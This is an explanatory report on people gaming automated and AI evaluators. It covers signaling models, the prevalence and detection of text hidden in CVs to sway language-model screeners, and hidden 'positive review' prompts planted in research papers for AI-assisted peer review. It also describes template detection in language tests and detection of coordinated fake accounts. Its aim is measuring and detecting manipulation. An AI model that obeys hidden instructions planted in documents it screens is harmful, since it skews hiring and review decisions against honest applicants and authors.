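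To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without any information from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The 19% is a simulated result, although Pagan and colleagues cite it as direct evidence of what AI use did on the platform. The real loss may have been smaller, because the simulation removed the information completely, while tailoring still had some effect on hiring on the platform.

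In the simulation, employers were no worse off overall, because workers competed more on price and wages fell by 5%. Able workers bore much of the loss. An operator that judges its evaluator by whether employers complain could therefore miss the problem.

The employers on the platform were people, and they soon gave less weight to tailoring. Before ChatGPT, three extra points were associated with a 30–40% higher chance of getting the job, but this fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its tool. An AI evaluator with a fixed rubric that rewards tailoring would have kept giving it high marks.

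This kind of exploit still does harm when everybody uses it. On Freelancer.com, the AI tool replaced the effort that had shown employers who was serious about the job. In the example with 100 applicants, by contrast, full adoption restored the right order because the evaluator could still detect each person's quality.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who use AI to produce evidence of their ability. The easier it is for weaker applicants to imitate good work, the more a strong one may have to produce to stand out. Suppose being recognized by an employer as a strong candidate is worth $1,000 to an applicant. Without AI, each page of a portfolio takes $200 worth of effort from a weak applicant and $100 from a strong one. Five pages are enough to make imitation pointless, and they take $500 worth of effort from the strong applicant. With AI, a page takes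 $50 worth of effort from the weak applicant and $40 from the strong one. Deterring imitation now requires twenty pages, which take $800 worth of effort from the strong applicant.

The employer learns as much as before, but the applicant pays more in total. If a page cost stronger and weaker applicants the same, the employer couldn't tell them apart by the number of pages they submitted. Vaccari also shows that a company selling AI assistance can profit from making it more useful to weaker applicants, because stronger ones then have to buy more. A coach could profit in the same way.

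### When people differ in how well they can game

Gaming by itself doesn't always make a score less informative, because a template that adds 5 points to everyone's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The trouble comes from differences between people. This is the main idea of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, where higher stakes cause people's actions to reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what the observer wants to know. A simpler version of the model appears in Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*:

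x = η + mβγ

Here x is the evidence a person submits, such as a test score. The operator wants to know the person's natural action η, which is what they would submit if nothing depended on it. Gaming ability γ is how much the person raises x in response to a given incentive. The incentive's strength is mβ, where β is how strongly the decision depends on x, and m is larger when x is easier to manipulate.

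Suppose one applicant has a natural score of 70 and a gaming ability of 2, and another has a natural score of 60 and a gaming ability of 10. With an incentive of 1, they score 72 and 70, and the better applicant is still ahead. With an incentive of 2, they score 74 and 80. If both had a gaming ability of 10, the gap would stay at 10 points whatever the incentive.

An operator can therefore make its score less informative by attaching higher stakes to it, and other people can do the same by using the score for their own decisions. Frankel and Kartik show that letting additional observers see people's actions can leave existing observers with worse information. If an immigration office starts to use a language test that universities already rely on, candidates have more reason to buy templates, and universities may learn less from the scores.

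Higher stakes don't always have this effect. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school exam or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider in the entrance exam, which is consistent with richer students paying for test preparation. Yet the entrance exam scores were better than the school exam scores at predicting how students would do at university. Perhaps many students don't try hard when nothing depends on the result, or those who prepare well for an exam also study well later.

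Frankel and Kartik note that scores need not lose information if better candidates also find it easier to raise them. An operator can check whether information has been lost by comparing scores with later results, before and after the stakes rise.

### Relying less on a score that people can game

If gaming ability does muddle the scores, Frankel and Kartik advise making the decision depend on them less than the data seem to justify. The table illustrates this with three choices of β, the weight the decision gives to the score. It assumes that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, and that gaming adds as much variation to scores as quality does when the decision follows the score one for one (β = 1). In each case the operator corrects for the average amount of gaming. The last column gives the average squared error of the operator's decisions as a share of what it would be if the operator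 ignored the scores.

| How the operator sets β | β | Variation in scores that comes from quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the rule to data from before people gamed it | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Refits to new data until the rule stops changing | 0.68 | 68% | 32% |
| Commits to the β with the lowest error | 0.59 | 74% | 29% |

The first rule does no better than ignoring the scores. Most of the improvement comes from refitting. Committing to an even lower β helps a little more, because people then have less reason to game the scores and the scores become cleaner. That commitment is hard to keep, because a fit to the cleaner data will give a β of 0.74, and the gaming would return if the operator raised β to that value.

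A small employer probably can't use this method, because its own rule hardly affects how people write their CVs. The employer would ignore useful information and get little in return. The method suits an evaluator that many people adapt to, such as a large marketplace or a test company.

It also has to be adapted for a contest. If an operator ranks applicants by a single score and takes the top ten, multiplying every score by 0.59 doesn't change who is chosen. The operator has to give the gameable evidence less weight relative to other evidence. Showing Pagan and colleagues' evaluators the CV had a similar effect, and Vaccari suggests using evidence that AI is less able to replace, such as supervised work trials.

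Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find another difference between contests and other uses of a score. In their model, making a metric less gameable always reduces average gaming when the metric is used to allocate a fixed number of places. When it is used to set a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, a partial fix can increase gaming if most of the variation in the metric was already gameable. People who rely on the metric trust it more after the fix and reward each point more, which outweighs the added difficulty of gaming it. A lender that removes one exploit from a badly compromised credit score may therefore see borrowers use the remaining exploits more.

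### Estimating the value for a particular evaluator

An operator can estimate how much an exploit is worth at different levels of use by adding it to stored submissions whose quality it knows independently. For a contest, the operator should use pools as large as its real ones and apply the exploit to one submission, then to a tenth, half and all of them. It should repeat the test with the exploit given only to weaker applicants, who have the most to gain. Baxi and colleagues also recommend testing several manipulated CVs at once, because testing only one can give a badly wrong estimate of how vulnerable a system is.

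Three results are worth recording at each level:

- How much better users do than they would if nobody had the exploit. This shows whether it has saturated.
- How much one more applicant would gain by joining, or lose by stopping. If this remains well above the price, people will keep using the exploit even after it has saturated.
- How many of the best applicants still get in. If the number recovers at full adoption, the evaluator can still tell users apart. If it doesn't, the exploit has replaced the evidence, and the operator needs a different source of it.

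For a test with a pass mark, the operator can measure how much a user gains from the exploit by altering one submission at a time. The operator should then compare the real quality of people with the same score as more people use the exploit, since universities and employers rely on the score to reflect that quality.

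## Measuring how common an exploit is in real submissions

An exploit's benefit depends on how many competitors use it, so an operator needs to know how many already do. For hidden text in CVs, published figures range from 0.01% to 41%, mostly because people counted different things.

The most detailed figure comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a search for hidden text in 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. hireEZ removed names and contact details before the search. Of these CVs, 83,277 came from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several companies' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

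### Two detectors for hidden text

A PDF can contain words that software extracts but a reader can't see. Both of the study's detectors look for this mismatch.

The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, works in two stages. A program inspects each piece of text and sets it aside as suspicious if:

- the font is smaller than 4 points
- the text colour nearly matches the background (a distance below 15 on a scale where black and white are about 442 apart)
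- that patch of the page looks almost uniform when the program draws it
- less than 1.5% of the patch differs from the background.

About 98% of CVs contain no suspicious text and pass immediately. For the rest, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads only the suspicious excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of layout. A single excerpt classified as an attempt is enough to flag the CV.

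The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image and separately extracts the text. GPT-5 compares the two for words that are in the text but not in the image, and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose. This can catch hiding methods that the four rules don't cover, but it takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents per CV, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for the cascade. Running it on the whole collection would have cost $2,680 instead of $20, so Zhang and colleagues used the cascade for their counts.

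### How often the detectors are wrong

Both detectors processed 62,029 CVs from the matching product. The page comparison tended to time out on very long CVs, so about a quarter of that dataset is missing from the test. The researchers then checked some of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
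| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimate each detector's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, at 86.1% for the cascade and 92.7% for the page comparison. The cascade's false alarms were typically decorative text, watermark fragments left by file converters, and unusual headers or footers. The page comparison sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

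The number of cases both detectors missed is harder to estimate. The researchers checked 100 unflagged CVs and found no hidden text, but a sample that small would contain none about 13% of the time even if 2% of unflagged CVs had it. The sample rules out only rates above about 3%, and 3% of 61,151 CVs is roughly 1,800, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

The overlap between the detectors gives a better estimate. The page comparison found 558 real cases, and the cascade also found 517 of them, or 93%. If the two detectors' misses were unrelated, the cascade would have caught about 93% of all cases, and both detectors would have missed only about 13 CVs. The misses are probably related, since both detectors rely on GPT-5's judgement, so the number missed by both is likely higher.

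Zhang and colleagues call their counts a conservative lower bound, which is true only if the cascade missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. By the estimate above, it missed about 7% of cases and 14% of its flags were false alarms, so the raw count could be slightly too high.

They also tested three general-purpose detectors, which read only the extracted text, on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two of them found 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the CVs without hidden text. A hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one once extracted, so a detector has to check what the page looks like. The test favoured the researchers' own two detectors, because both had already flagged all 100 cases.

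### What applicants hide

The cascade flagged 2,030 CVs, 1.19% of those from the matching product and 0.91% of those from the applicant-tracking systems. If its precision was the same in both, about 0.9% of all the CVs contained hidden manipulation. At that rate, a CV with hidden text will usually be the only such CV in a pool of ten, which is when Baxi and colleagues found injected sentences most valuable.

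Most of these applicants gave the model no instructions, though Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection. The hidden text was only professional content, most often a list of skills, in 90.5% of the flagged CVs in the matching product and 95.7% of those in the applicant-tracking systems. Some applicants copied the job requirements or added a certificate. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before screening with language models became common, presumably to fool keyword matchers.

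Only about 140 of the 196,682 CVs, or one in 1,400, were flagged for hidden instructions. All of the instructions were in ordinary readable language, and the researchers found none of the strange-looking strings that academic studies produce by optimising text against a particular model.

The share of CVs that were flagged differed little between industries. Technology, information and media had by far the most flagged CVs (279 and 180 in the two datasets), but only because it had so many applicants. Its rates of 1.26% and 1.04% were close to average. Engineering and IT jobs also had many flagged CVs because they had many applicants, and their rates were close to average too. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both datasets. Rates in entertainment and real estate also looked high, but they were based on 13 or fewer flagged CVs.

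Some of these differences may come from detector errors. Arts and design was among the job categories with the highest rates, and designers may use more of the decorative text that causes false alarms. Even a real difference would barely help anyone decide whom to suspect. In the matching product, for example, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's.

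### Is hidden text spreading?

In a Duke University article, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". Zhang and colleagues report that the share of CVs with hidden text fell slightly over the same period. Both can be true because the first is a count and the second is a share.

In the applicant-tracking data, the cascade flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs in each half-year from late 2019 to the end of 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Changes in single months mean little because, with about 4,900 CVs a month, a constant rate of 1.19% would still produce monthly shares from 0.9% to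 1.5% by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many altered CVs the matching product received each month by multiplying that month's share by the total number of CVs. This count kept growing. They don't give a sevenfold figure, but Kingery's dates match this series, and the sevenfold rise must be in the count because the monthly share stayed between about 0.8% and 1.6%. If the count rose sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the product must have been handling about ten times as many CVs. A CV from late 2025 was less likely to contain hidden text than one from mid-2024.

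An operator needs the count to plan how many reviewers to hire, and the share to find out whether coaching is changing what applicants do. The researchers suspect that publicity drove the 2024 jump and that applicants later became more cautious, but they didn't test either idea. Applicants may also have moved to tricks the cascade misses.

### Why other figures are so different

*RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes monitoring at the job site Indeed, where a language model checks 5% of the CVs uploaded each day. The paper puts the share with injected text at 0.01% or more. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star. But in Greenhouse's own survey, *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters.

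| Share | Source | Counted among | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% or more | Augey and colleagues | CVs uploaded to Indeed | Text that tries to manipulate a screening model |
| About 0.07% | Zhang and colleagues | CVs held by hireEZ | Hidden instructions |
| About 1% | Zhang and colleagues | CVs held by hireEZ | Any text hidden to influence screening |
| 1% | Greenhouse, in The Star | CVs on its platform | A "trick" |
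| About 10% | ManpowerGroup, in The Star | CVs it scans with AI | Hidden text |
| 41% | Greenhouse | US job seekers in a survey | Saying they have used hidden text |

The hireEZ figure is about 100 times Indeed's, but much of that gap exists because the two companies count different things. Indeed's classifier uses extracted text rather than the page's appearance and mainly looks for instructions, so it would miss most hidden lists of skills. If we count only instructions at hireEZ, its figure is about seven times Indeed's. Indeed's figure is also a minimum, and the two companies have different applicants.

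ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about a tenth of the CVs it scans with AI, or around 100,000 a year, which implies that it scans about a million. This rate is harder to explain. The firm may be counting layout accidents, but hireEZ's visual rules flagged only about 2% of CVs, even before GPT-5 filtered out the innocent ones. ManpowerGroup may use looser rules or attract different applicants. A ManpowerGroup executive gave the figure to a reporter without an error rate.

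The survey counted people who had ever used hidden text, while the other figures count documents that contain it. This difference can't account for the whole gap. If 41% of applicants were users and everyone sent the same number of CVs, users would have to hide text in only about one in 40 of their CVs for 1% of all CVs to contain it. That is unlikely, because someone who has added hidden text to a file has little reason to remove it.

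More likely, many respondents understood the question broadly and were thinking of keywords they had copied from the job advertisement. In the same survey, 36% said they had used AI to change their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, which could include blurring the room behind them. Greenhouse's announcement gives the number of respondents but not how the company found them or how it worded the question.

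The survey also found that 22% of US hiring managers had caught hidden prompts in CVs, which fits a rate of 1% quite well. At that rate, a manager who received just 25 CVs would have a 22% chance of getting at least one with hidden text.

Several of these companies also profit from concern about manipulation. In November 2025, hireEZ (2025) announced ResumeSense, a feature that flags hidden text, for the same matching product that supplied the study's data. One of the study's authors works for hireEZ, and another was its chief AI scientist while the company collected the data. Greenhouse recommends identity checks and sells tools that check whether applicants are real. Still, the hireEZ estimate deserves more weight than the other vendors' figures because the researchers published their methods, hand checks and detector code.

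### Hidden prompts in research papers

Some researchers hide prompts in their papers in case a peer reviewer asks a language model for an assessment. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported such prompts in preprints, papers posted before peer review, from 14 institutions in eight countries. Crouse (2025), in *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*, puts the number of papers at 17. The journal Nature found 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and also found 18, all on the preprint server arXiv.

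These numbers can't be turned into a rate because a phrase search finds only the wording the searcher thought of. Augey and colleagues tested a list of 35 phrases on 168 real CVs with injected text, and it caught only 37% of them. Lin calls his count a lower bound and adds that authors could put a prompt in the version reviewers see and delete it before publication.

There is some evidence that authors hide prompts in their papers. The organisers of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers. Murray's *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that compares a document's extracted text with the words that character-recognition software can read on the page. Murray ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by the conference, and it flagged three, all of them false alarms. It found the hidden prompts in all 113 documents that Murray had collected from the web,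 including 64 PDF CVs. But the tool looks for hidden text that resembles a list of known phrases, and Murray had found most of those documents by searching for such phrases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar wording.

In July 2025, Lin found no hidden prompts on the preprint server SSRN or in published papers. Examples have since been found in both. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who looks for problems in published research, found a prompt inside a figure in an SSRN preprint. The journal version of that paper didn't contain the prompt. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that another paper had been published with its prompt still in place, and that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it for breaching editorial policies.

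Scanning the copies that reviewers receive would avoid the problem of deleted prompts, but it could pick up prompts that the authors didn't write. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, added hidden prompts to submitted papers to catch reviewers who use AI, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

Scans for hidden text miss exploits in the visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

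### Correcting a raw count

An operator can correct the share of submissions its detector flags if it knows how often the detector is wrong. Let p be the true share of submissions with the exploit. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of those that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean submissions that it flags. The total share flagged, q, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

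and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 1.5% of CVs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The true share is 0.8 / 79.3, or about 1.0%. This is how 100,000 CVs would divide:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the exploit | 807 | 202 | 1,009 |
| Clean | 693 | 98,298 | 98,991 |
| Total | 1,500 | 98,500 | 100,000 |

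The raw count is about 50% higher than the true count. Only 54% of the flagged applicants used the exploit, and the other 693 were false positives.

When an exploit is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.2% instead of 0.7% in this example, the true share would be only 0.4%. At 1.5%, false alarms would account for all the flags. Testing the detector on 1,000 clean CVs doesn't measure the rate precisely enough. Seven false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a rate from 0.3% to 1.4%, which would put the true share between 0.1% and 1.5%.

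It is usually easier to check a random sample of the flagged submissions by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did, and use

p = q × precision / s

If 108 of 200 flagged CVs are real cases, the precision is 54%, give or take 7 points, and the true share is between 0.9% and 1.1%. The operator still needs the detector's sensitivity, which it can estimate by adding known exploits to clean submissions and counting how many the detector catches. This estimate won't cover exploits that nobody thought to add.

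An operator can't assume that a detector's precision in somebody else's test will hold for its own submissions, because precision falls as the exploit gets rarer. The best version of Augey and colleagues' detector found 165 of 168 real injected CVs and wrongly flagged 3 of 1,777 clean ones, a precision of 98%. At Indeed's estimated rate of 0.01%, a million CVs would include 100 injected ones. With the same error rates, the detector would catch 98 of them and wrongly flag about 1,700 clean CVs, a precision of about 5%. Precision might be higher in practice, since the clean CVs in the test may have been harder than average to classify.

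### Intent, coordination and success

Even a perfectly corrected figure doesn't show what the applicants intended. Tianlong Chen, who co-wrote the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. The people who checked the flagged CVs had to infer intent from the documents. They also didn't check whether applicants had the skills listed in the hidden text. If an applicant did have them, the text may have corrected a score that was too low.

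Some researchers who hid prompts in their papers said they were setting a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin doubts this because a neutral instruction would work just as well as a trap, yet all 18 prompts favoured the author. He thinks the motives ranged from naive copying to calculated manipulation.

A prevalence figure also doesn't show whether users are connected. Seven of Lin's 18 papers contained the same sentence, which suggests that the authors copied it from each other or from a common source. A hundred CVs with hidden text could come from a hundred people acting separately or from the clients of one coach, and the operator can only find out by comparing the submissions.

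We also don't know whether the hidden text at hireEZ worked. Injected sentences can change a language model's rankings in experiments, but Zhang and colleagues had no record of hiring decisions. They chose not to test the text on live systems because doing so could harm applicants. An operator can check its own system by rescoring flagged CVs with the hidden text removed.

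## Detecting shared exploits by comparing submissions

Comparing submissions can reveal exploits that checking each one alone would miss. Hughes and Clesham explain that a generic essay template can look relevant to the question when read by itself, so both expert raters and Pearson's older content checks have trouble identifying it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates use the same essay template. A rater who marks 100 of the essays will see it once on average, and has about a one in four chance of seeing it more than once. By the time a rater recognises it, they have already marked the first copy as ordinary work. A program that compares all 10,000 essays can match all 100 copies with each other.

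### How Pearson matches templates

Pearson's detector looks for known templates, so the company first has to collect them. It measures the similarity between a large number of real essays and extracts the passages that recur. Researchers then remove phrases that help to organise any essay, such as "in conclusion". Hughes and Clesham say the researchers can trace every remaining template to a preparation website or forum.

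The researchers also checked whether the speaking templates they had collected were tied to particular questions. They found no link, which suggests that the questions hadn't leaked, since someone who knows a question in advance can memorise an answer to it. Some test takers even decide which colours and numbers to mention before seeing the picture they must describe.

Because test takers mix passages from several templates, Samant and colleagues cut each template into smaller parts called sub-templates. Their program slides a window of a few words along the essay and compares it with similar windows on the sub-templates and the exam question. It measures the difference by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The program allows a few edits, so a typing error or a changed word doesn't prevent a match.

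The program then calculates six features of the essay, three counts and three percentages. For example, a 250-word essay might have 180 words that match a template, 30 that repeat the question and 40 that are the candidate's own.

| What the program measures | Number of words | Share of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Words that match no template | 70 | 28% |
| Words that don't repeat the question | 220 | 88% |
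| Words that do neither ("authentic" words) | 40 | 16% |

A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, turns the six numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Samant and colleagues chose this over training a language model directly on the essays because they expected a language model to learn the particular templates in the training data and miss new ones. The six numbers depend on how much of an essay matches the list, whatever the list contains, so Pearson can add a template without retraining the random forest.

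### What the detector catches

Experts labelled 319 essays as having little or no template text, some, or a significant amount, and the researchers counted only the last group as gaming. They trained the model on 213 essays and tested it on the other 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 test essays with a significant amount of template text and none of the other 51, giving a precision of 100% and a recall (sensitivity) of 58.2%.

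The researchers chose this balance deliberately. The model flagged only essays that scored at least 0.8, because in the version Pearson launched in 2022, a flagged response automatically got zero. Some of the essays it missed contained less template text than those it was confident about, and the human raters had been stricter. Others used templates that weren't on the list.

The 100% precision is uncertain because it is based on only 32 flags. A detector that was wrong on about 9% of its flags would still get all 32 right about one time in 20. In addition, more than half of the test essays were heavily templated, which makes the precision higher than it would be where templates are rarer.

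Pearson's larger validation used 2,000 essays, and its two raters agreed on 1,530 of them. Among those, the detector flagged 16 that both raters had passed. Hughes and Clesham report that all 16 contained significant amounts of template text, so they count none as false positives. The raters may well have missed the templates, but whoever reviewed the 16 essays knew the detector had flagged them, and a blind review would have been a fairer test. The analysis also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where mistakes are most likely.

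### Detection rates that jump and decay

After Pearson released its first model, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that test takers had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Recent essays did contain new templates, and influencers and forum users were announcing that the algorithm had changed. Pearson added the new templates to its list, built a process to discover more automatically, and released an updated model.

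Over several months, the detection rate jumped after each release, then declined as word spread and coaches changed their templates. This is adversarial drift, a change in submissions caused by people adapting to a detector or scorer. Operators of spam filters and fraud detectors have long had the same problem.

Pearson redacted the percentages and dates from the published graph, so it shows the pattern but not whether a typical jump was from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 40%, or whether coaches needed a week or three months to catch up. Another test company therefore can't use the graph to decide how often to update its own detector.

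A falling detection rate can mean that fewer people use templates or that they use ones the detector misses. Suppose a detector flags 10% of essays in the month of its release and 4% six months later. The operator can find out more by keeping the essays and running the next version on both months, using the same cut-off because a laxer one for either month would raise that month's rate. If the new version flags 11% of the early essays and 10% of the late ones, most users had switched to templates that the old version missed. If it flags 11% and 4%, many of them probably stopped using templates, unless they moved to something that neither version detects.

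Some of the advice also moved towards honest writing, with more videos about answering the question in correct English. Samant and colleagues find this encouraging. But the advice also included filling a template's gaps with more than single words, which helps people write more of their own text and makes the template harder to detect. The researchers didn't count the videos or measure whether anyone's English improved.

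Pearson has also kept changing the test. In July 2025, it announced two new speaking tasks and said that AI and human experts would work together to better detect copied responses (Pearson, 2025).

### Is a repeated phrase a coincidence?

Before an operator adds a repeated passage to its list, it should ask how often independent writers would produce the same words. Suppose honest writers use a certain phrase once in 50,000 essays, and it appears in six of this month's 10,000. If the writers worked independently, the operator would expect 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.2 essays with the phrase. For a rare phrase, the number of essays that contain it follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k essays is

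e^(−0.2) × 0.2^k / k!

Adding this up for six or more gives about 7 in 100 million. That would be strong evidence if an operator tested only one phrase, but it tests many. The table shows how many false alarms it should expect from a million phrases that are all this rare.

| Flag the phrase if it appears in at least | Chance for one phrase | False alarms among a million phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 essays | 1.8% | 17,500 |
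| 3 essays | 0.11% | 1,150 |
| 4 essays | 6 in 100,000 | 57 |
| 5 essays | 2 in a million | 2.3 |
| 6 essays | 7 in 100 million | 0.07 |

Four matches would be strong evidence of a common source if the operator had picked the phrase in advance, for example from a coach's video, but weak evidence if they were the best result of a search through a million phrases. If the operator requires six matches, the whole search should produce about 0.07 false alarms, so a phrase that meets this threshold very likely has a common source.

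However, that source may be innocent. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 candidates learned English from the same textbook, which contains the phrase, and 3% of them use it. The textbook alone accounts for six essays on average, and the chance of six or more is nearly 60%. The calculation assumed that honest writers choose their words independently, but people who share a textbook, a teacher or a first language don't.

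The question's own wording causes the same problem on a larger scale. If 10,000 honest candidates answer a question about "affordable housing for young families" and one in a hundred repeats those words, 100 essays will contain a phrase that hardly ever appeared in essays on other topics. Pearson avoids some of this by matching essays against the question separately. An operator can also check whether a phrase appears in answers to several unrelated questions, as a reusable template would. Stock phrases from a textbook can also appear across questions, so the operator should estimate how often honest candidates use a phrase separately for each region or first language.

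Even without these problems, the honest rate is hard to measure. An operator that finds the phrase once in 50,000 honest essays might estimate its rate at 1 in 50,000, but a single case is also compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 9,000. At that rate, the chance of six or more matches among 10,000 essays is about 1 in 1,000, so testing a million such phrases would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The reference essays also need to be honest, because if some of them already contain the template, its phrases will look like common English and the test will miss them.

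### Other ways to find shared exploits

Text matching is only one way to compare submissions. The alternatives need different data, and each has its own blind spot.

| Method | What the operator needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering near-copies | The full text of all submissions | Reworded copies, and templates with a single user |
| Finding groups of accounts | Repeated, time-stamped actions by the same accounts | People who submit once, and groups that spread out their actions |
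| Comparing wrong answers | Answers to the same multiple-choice questions | Open answers, and coaching that leads to correct ones |
| Monitoring scores over time | Past scores and a regular sample of blind human marks | Exploits with few users |
| Ranking likely gamers | Many submissions from each school, firm or seller, with background data | Gaming that everybody does equally |

Clustering groups submissions that resemble each other without needing a list of known templates, and Pearson uses it to look for new templates. Ten thousand essays make 50 million pairs, and a million essays make 500 billion, so the operator might compare only essays that share at least one rare phrase. If essay A resembles B and B resembles C, simple clustering can put all three in one cluster even if A and C have nothing in common, so reviewers should look for a passage that most of the cluster shares.

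### Groups of accounts

Sellers, reviewers and social media creators act repeatedly, and a group that coordinates leaves a pattern in who did what and when. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used against fake Likes. Sellers of Likes control a limited number of accounts, so they must reuse them for many customers. The system looks for "lockstep" behaviour, in which at least n accounts like the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page all falling within a short period. A looser version also catches accounts that join in for most but not all of the Pages.

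CopyCatch works for actions that an account can perform only once, such as liking a Page. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to repeated actions, such as uploading photos. Its system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they have the same target or come from the same internet address, and happen within, say, an hour of each other. It then calculates the share of two accounts' actions that match over a longer period, such as a week, and clusters accounts with a high share. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and found over 99% of the flags were right.

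Fake accounts can try to look normal by following celebrities or reviewing popular products. *FRAUDAR*, by Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), is designed to work despite this camouflage. In its simplest form, it scores a group by dividing the number of links inside the group by the number of accounts and customers in it. If 50 fake accounts all follow the same 20 customers, the group has 1,000 links and 70 members, so its density is about 14. Following celebrities doesn't lower this density because those links go outside the group. The algorithm starts with the whole network, repeatedly removes the member that contributes least, and returns the densest group found along the way. On Twitter data from 2009, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used follower-buying services.

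*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) applies CopyCatch to the stars that users give GitHub projects, and adds a check for accounts that star one project and then do almost nothing else. The resulting tool, StarScout, found 6.0 million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. In a malware campaign that others had already confirmed, it caught 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. An innocent newcomer who stars one project and loses interest looks just like a throwaway account, so StarScout ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. Fifty is often the smallest number that merchants sell.

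In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the links between products and reviewers, including for new products with few reviews. Its accuracy reached 89.8% on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Accuracy counts correct decisions about honest and fake reviewers together, so these figures don't show how many of the flagged reviewers were honest.

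Most of this is useless for a language test or a job opening, where each person submits once. The operator might still find links between applicants, such as a shared device, internet address or payment card, but families, schools and libraries share these too.

### Honest people also form groups

A group-detection algorithm will nearly always find a group. The important question is whether independent people would have formed one as well, and Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, show how much the answer depends on what counts as chance. They studied 26 known influence campaigns on social media. For each pair of accounts, they calculated p, the probability that two independent accounts would act so close together in time. A pair's score is

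−ln(p) − 1

which averages zero if the accounts are independent. A group's signal is the average score of its pairs.

Iannucci and colleagues then worked out how strong the signal must be for a fast algorithm to detect a group of k accounts among n. With their two tests, it has to exceed the smaller of

√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

Detecting a group of 50 among 10,000 accounts requires a signal of about 2.0, which corresponds to a typical p of around 0.05. Detecting a group of 500 requires a signal of only 0.057, which is barely different from chance. Very slight similarities between clients could therefore reveal a large coaching operation.

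But an error in defining how much similarity to expect by chance can be as large as such a slight similarity. Under the simplest definition that Iannucci and colleagues tested, ordinary accounts typically had an average score of 0.055, because people keep similar hours and react to the same news. Stricter definitions attributed most of this similarity to chance, but also some of the real coordination. The share of cases in which detection should be easy ranged from 84% under the simplest definition to 36% under the strictest.

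They also tested whether a group's density alone is good evidence. Under one definition of chance, theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible in 36 cases. An algorithm still found a significantly dense group in 34 of them, but only 11 of those groups contained more of the campaign's accounts than a random selection would.

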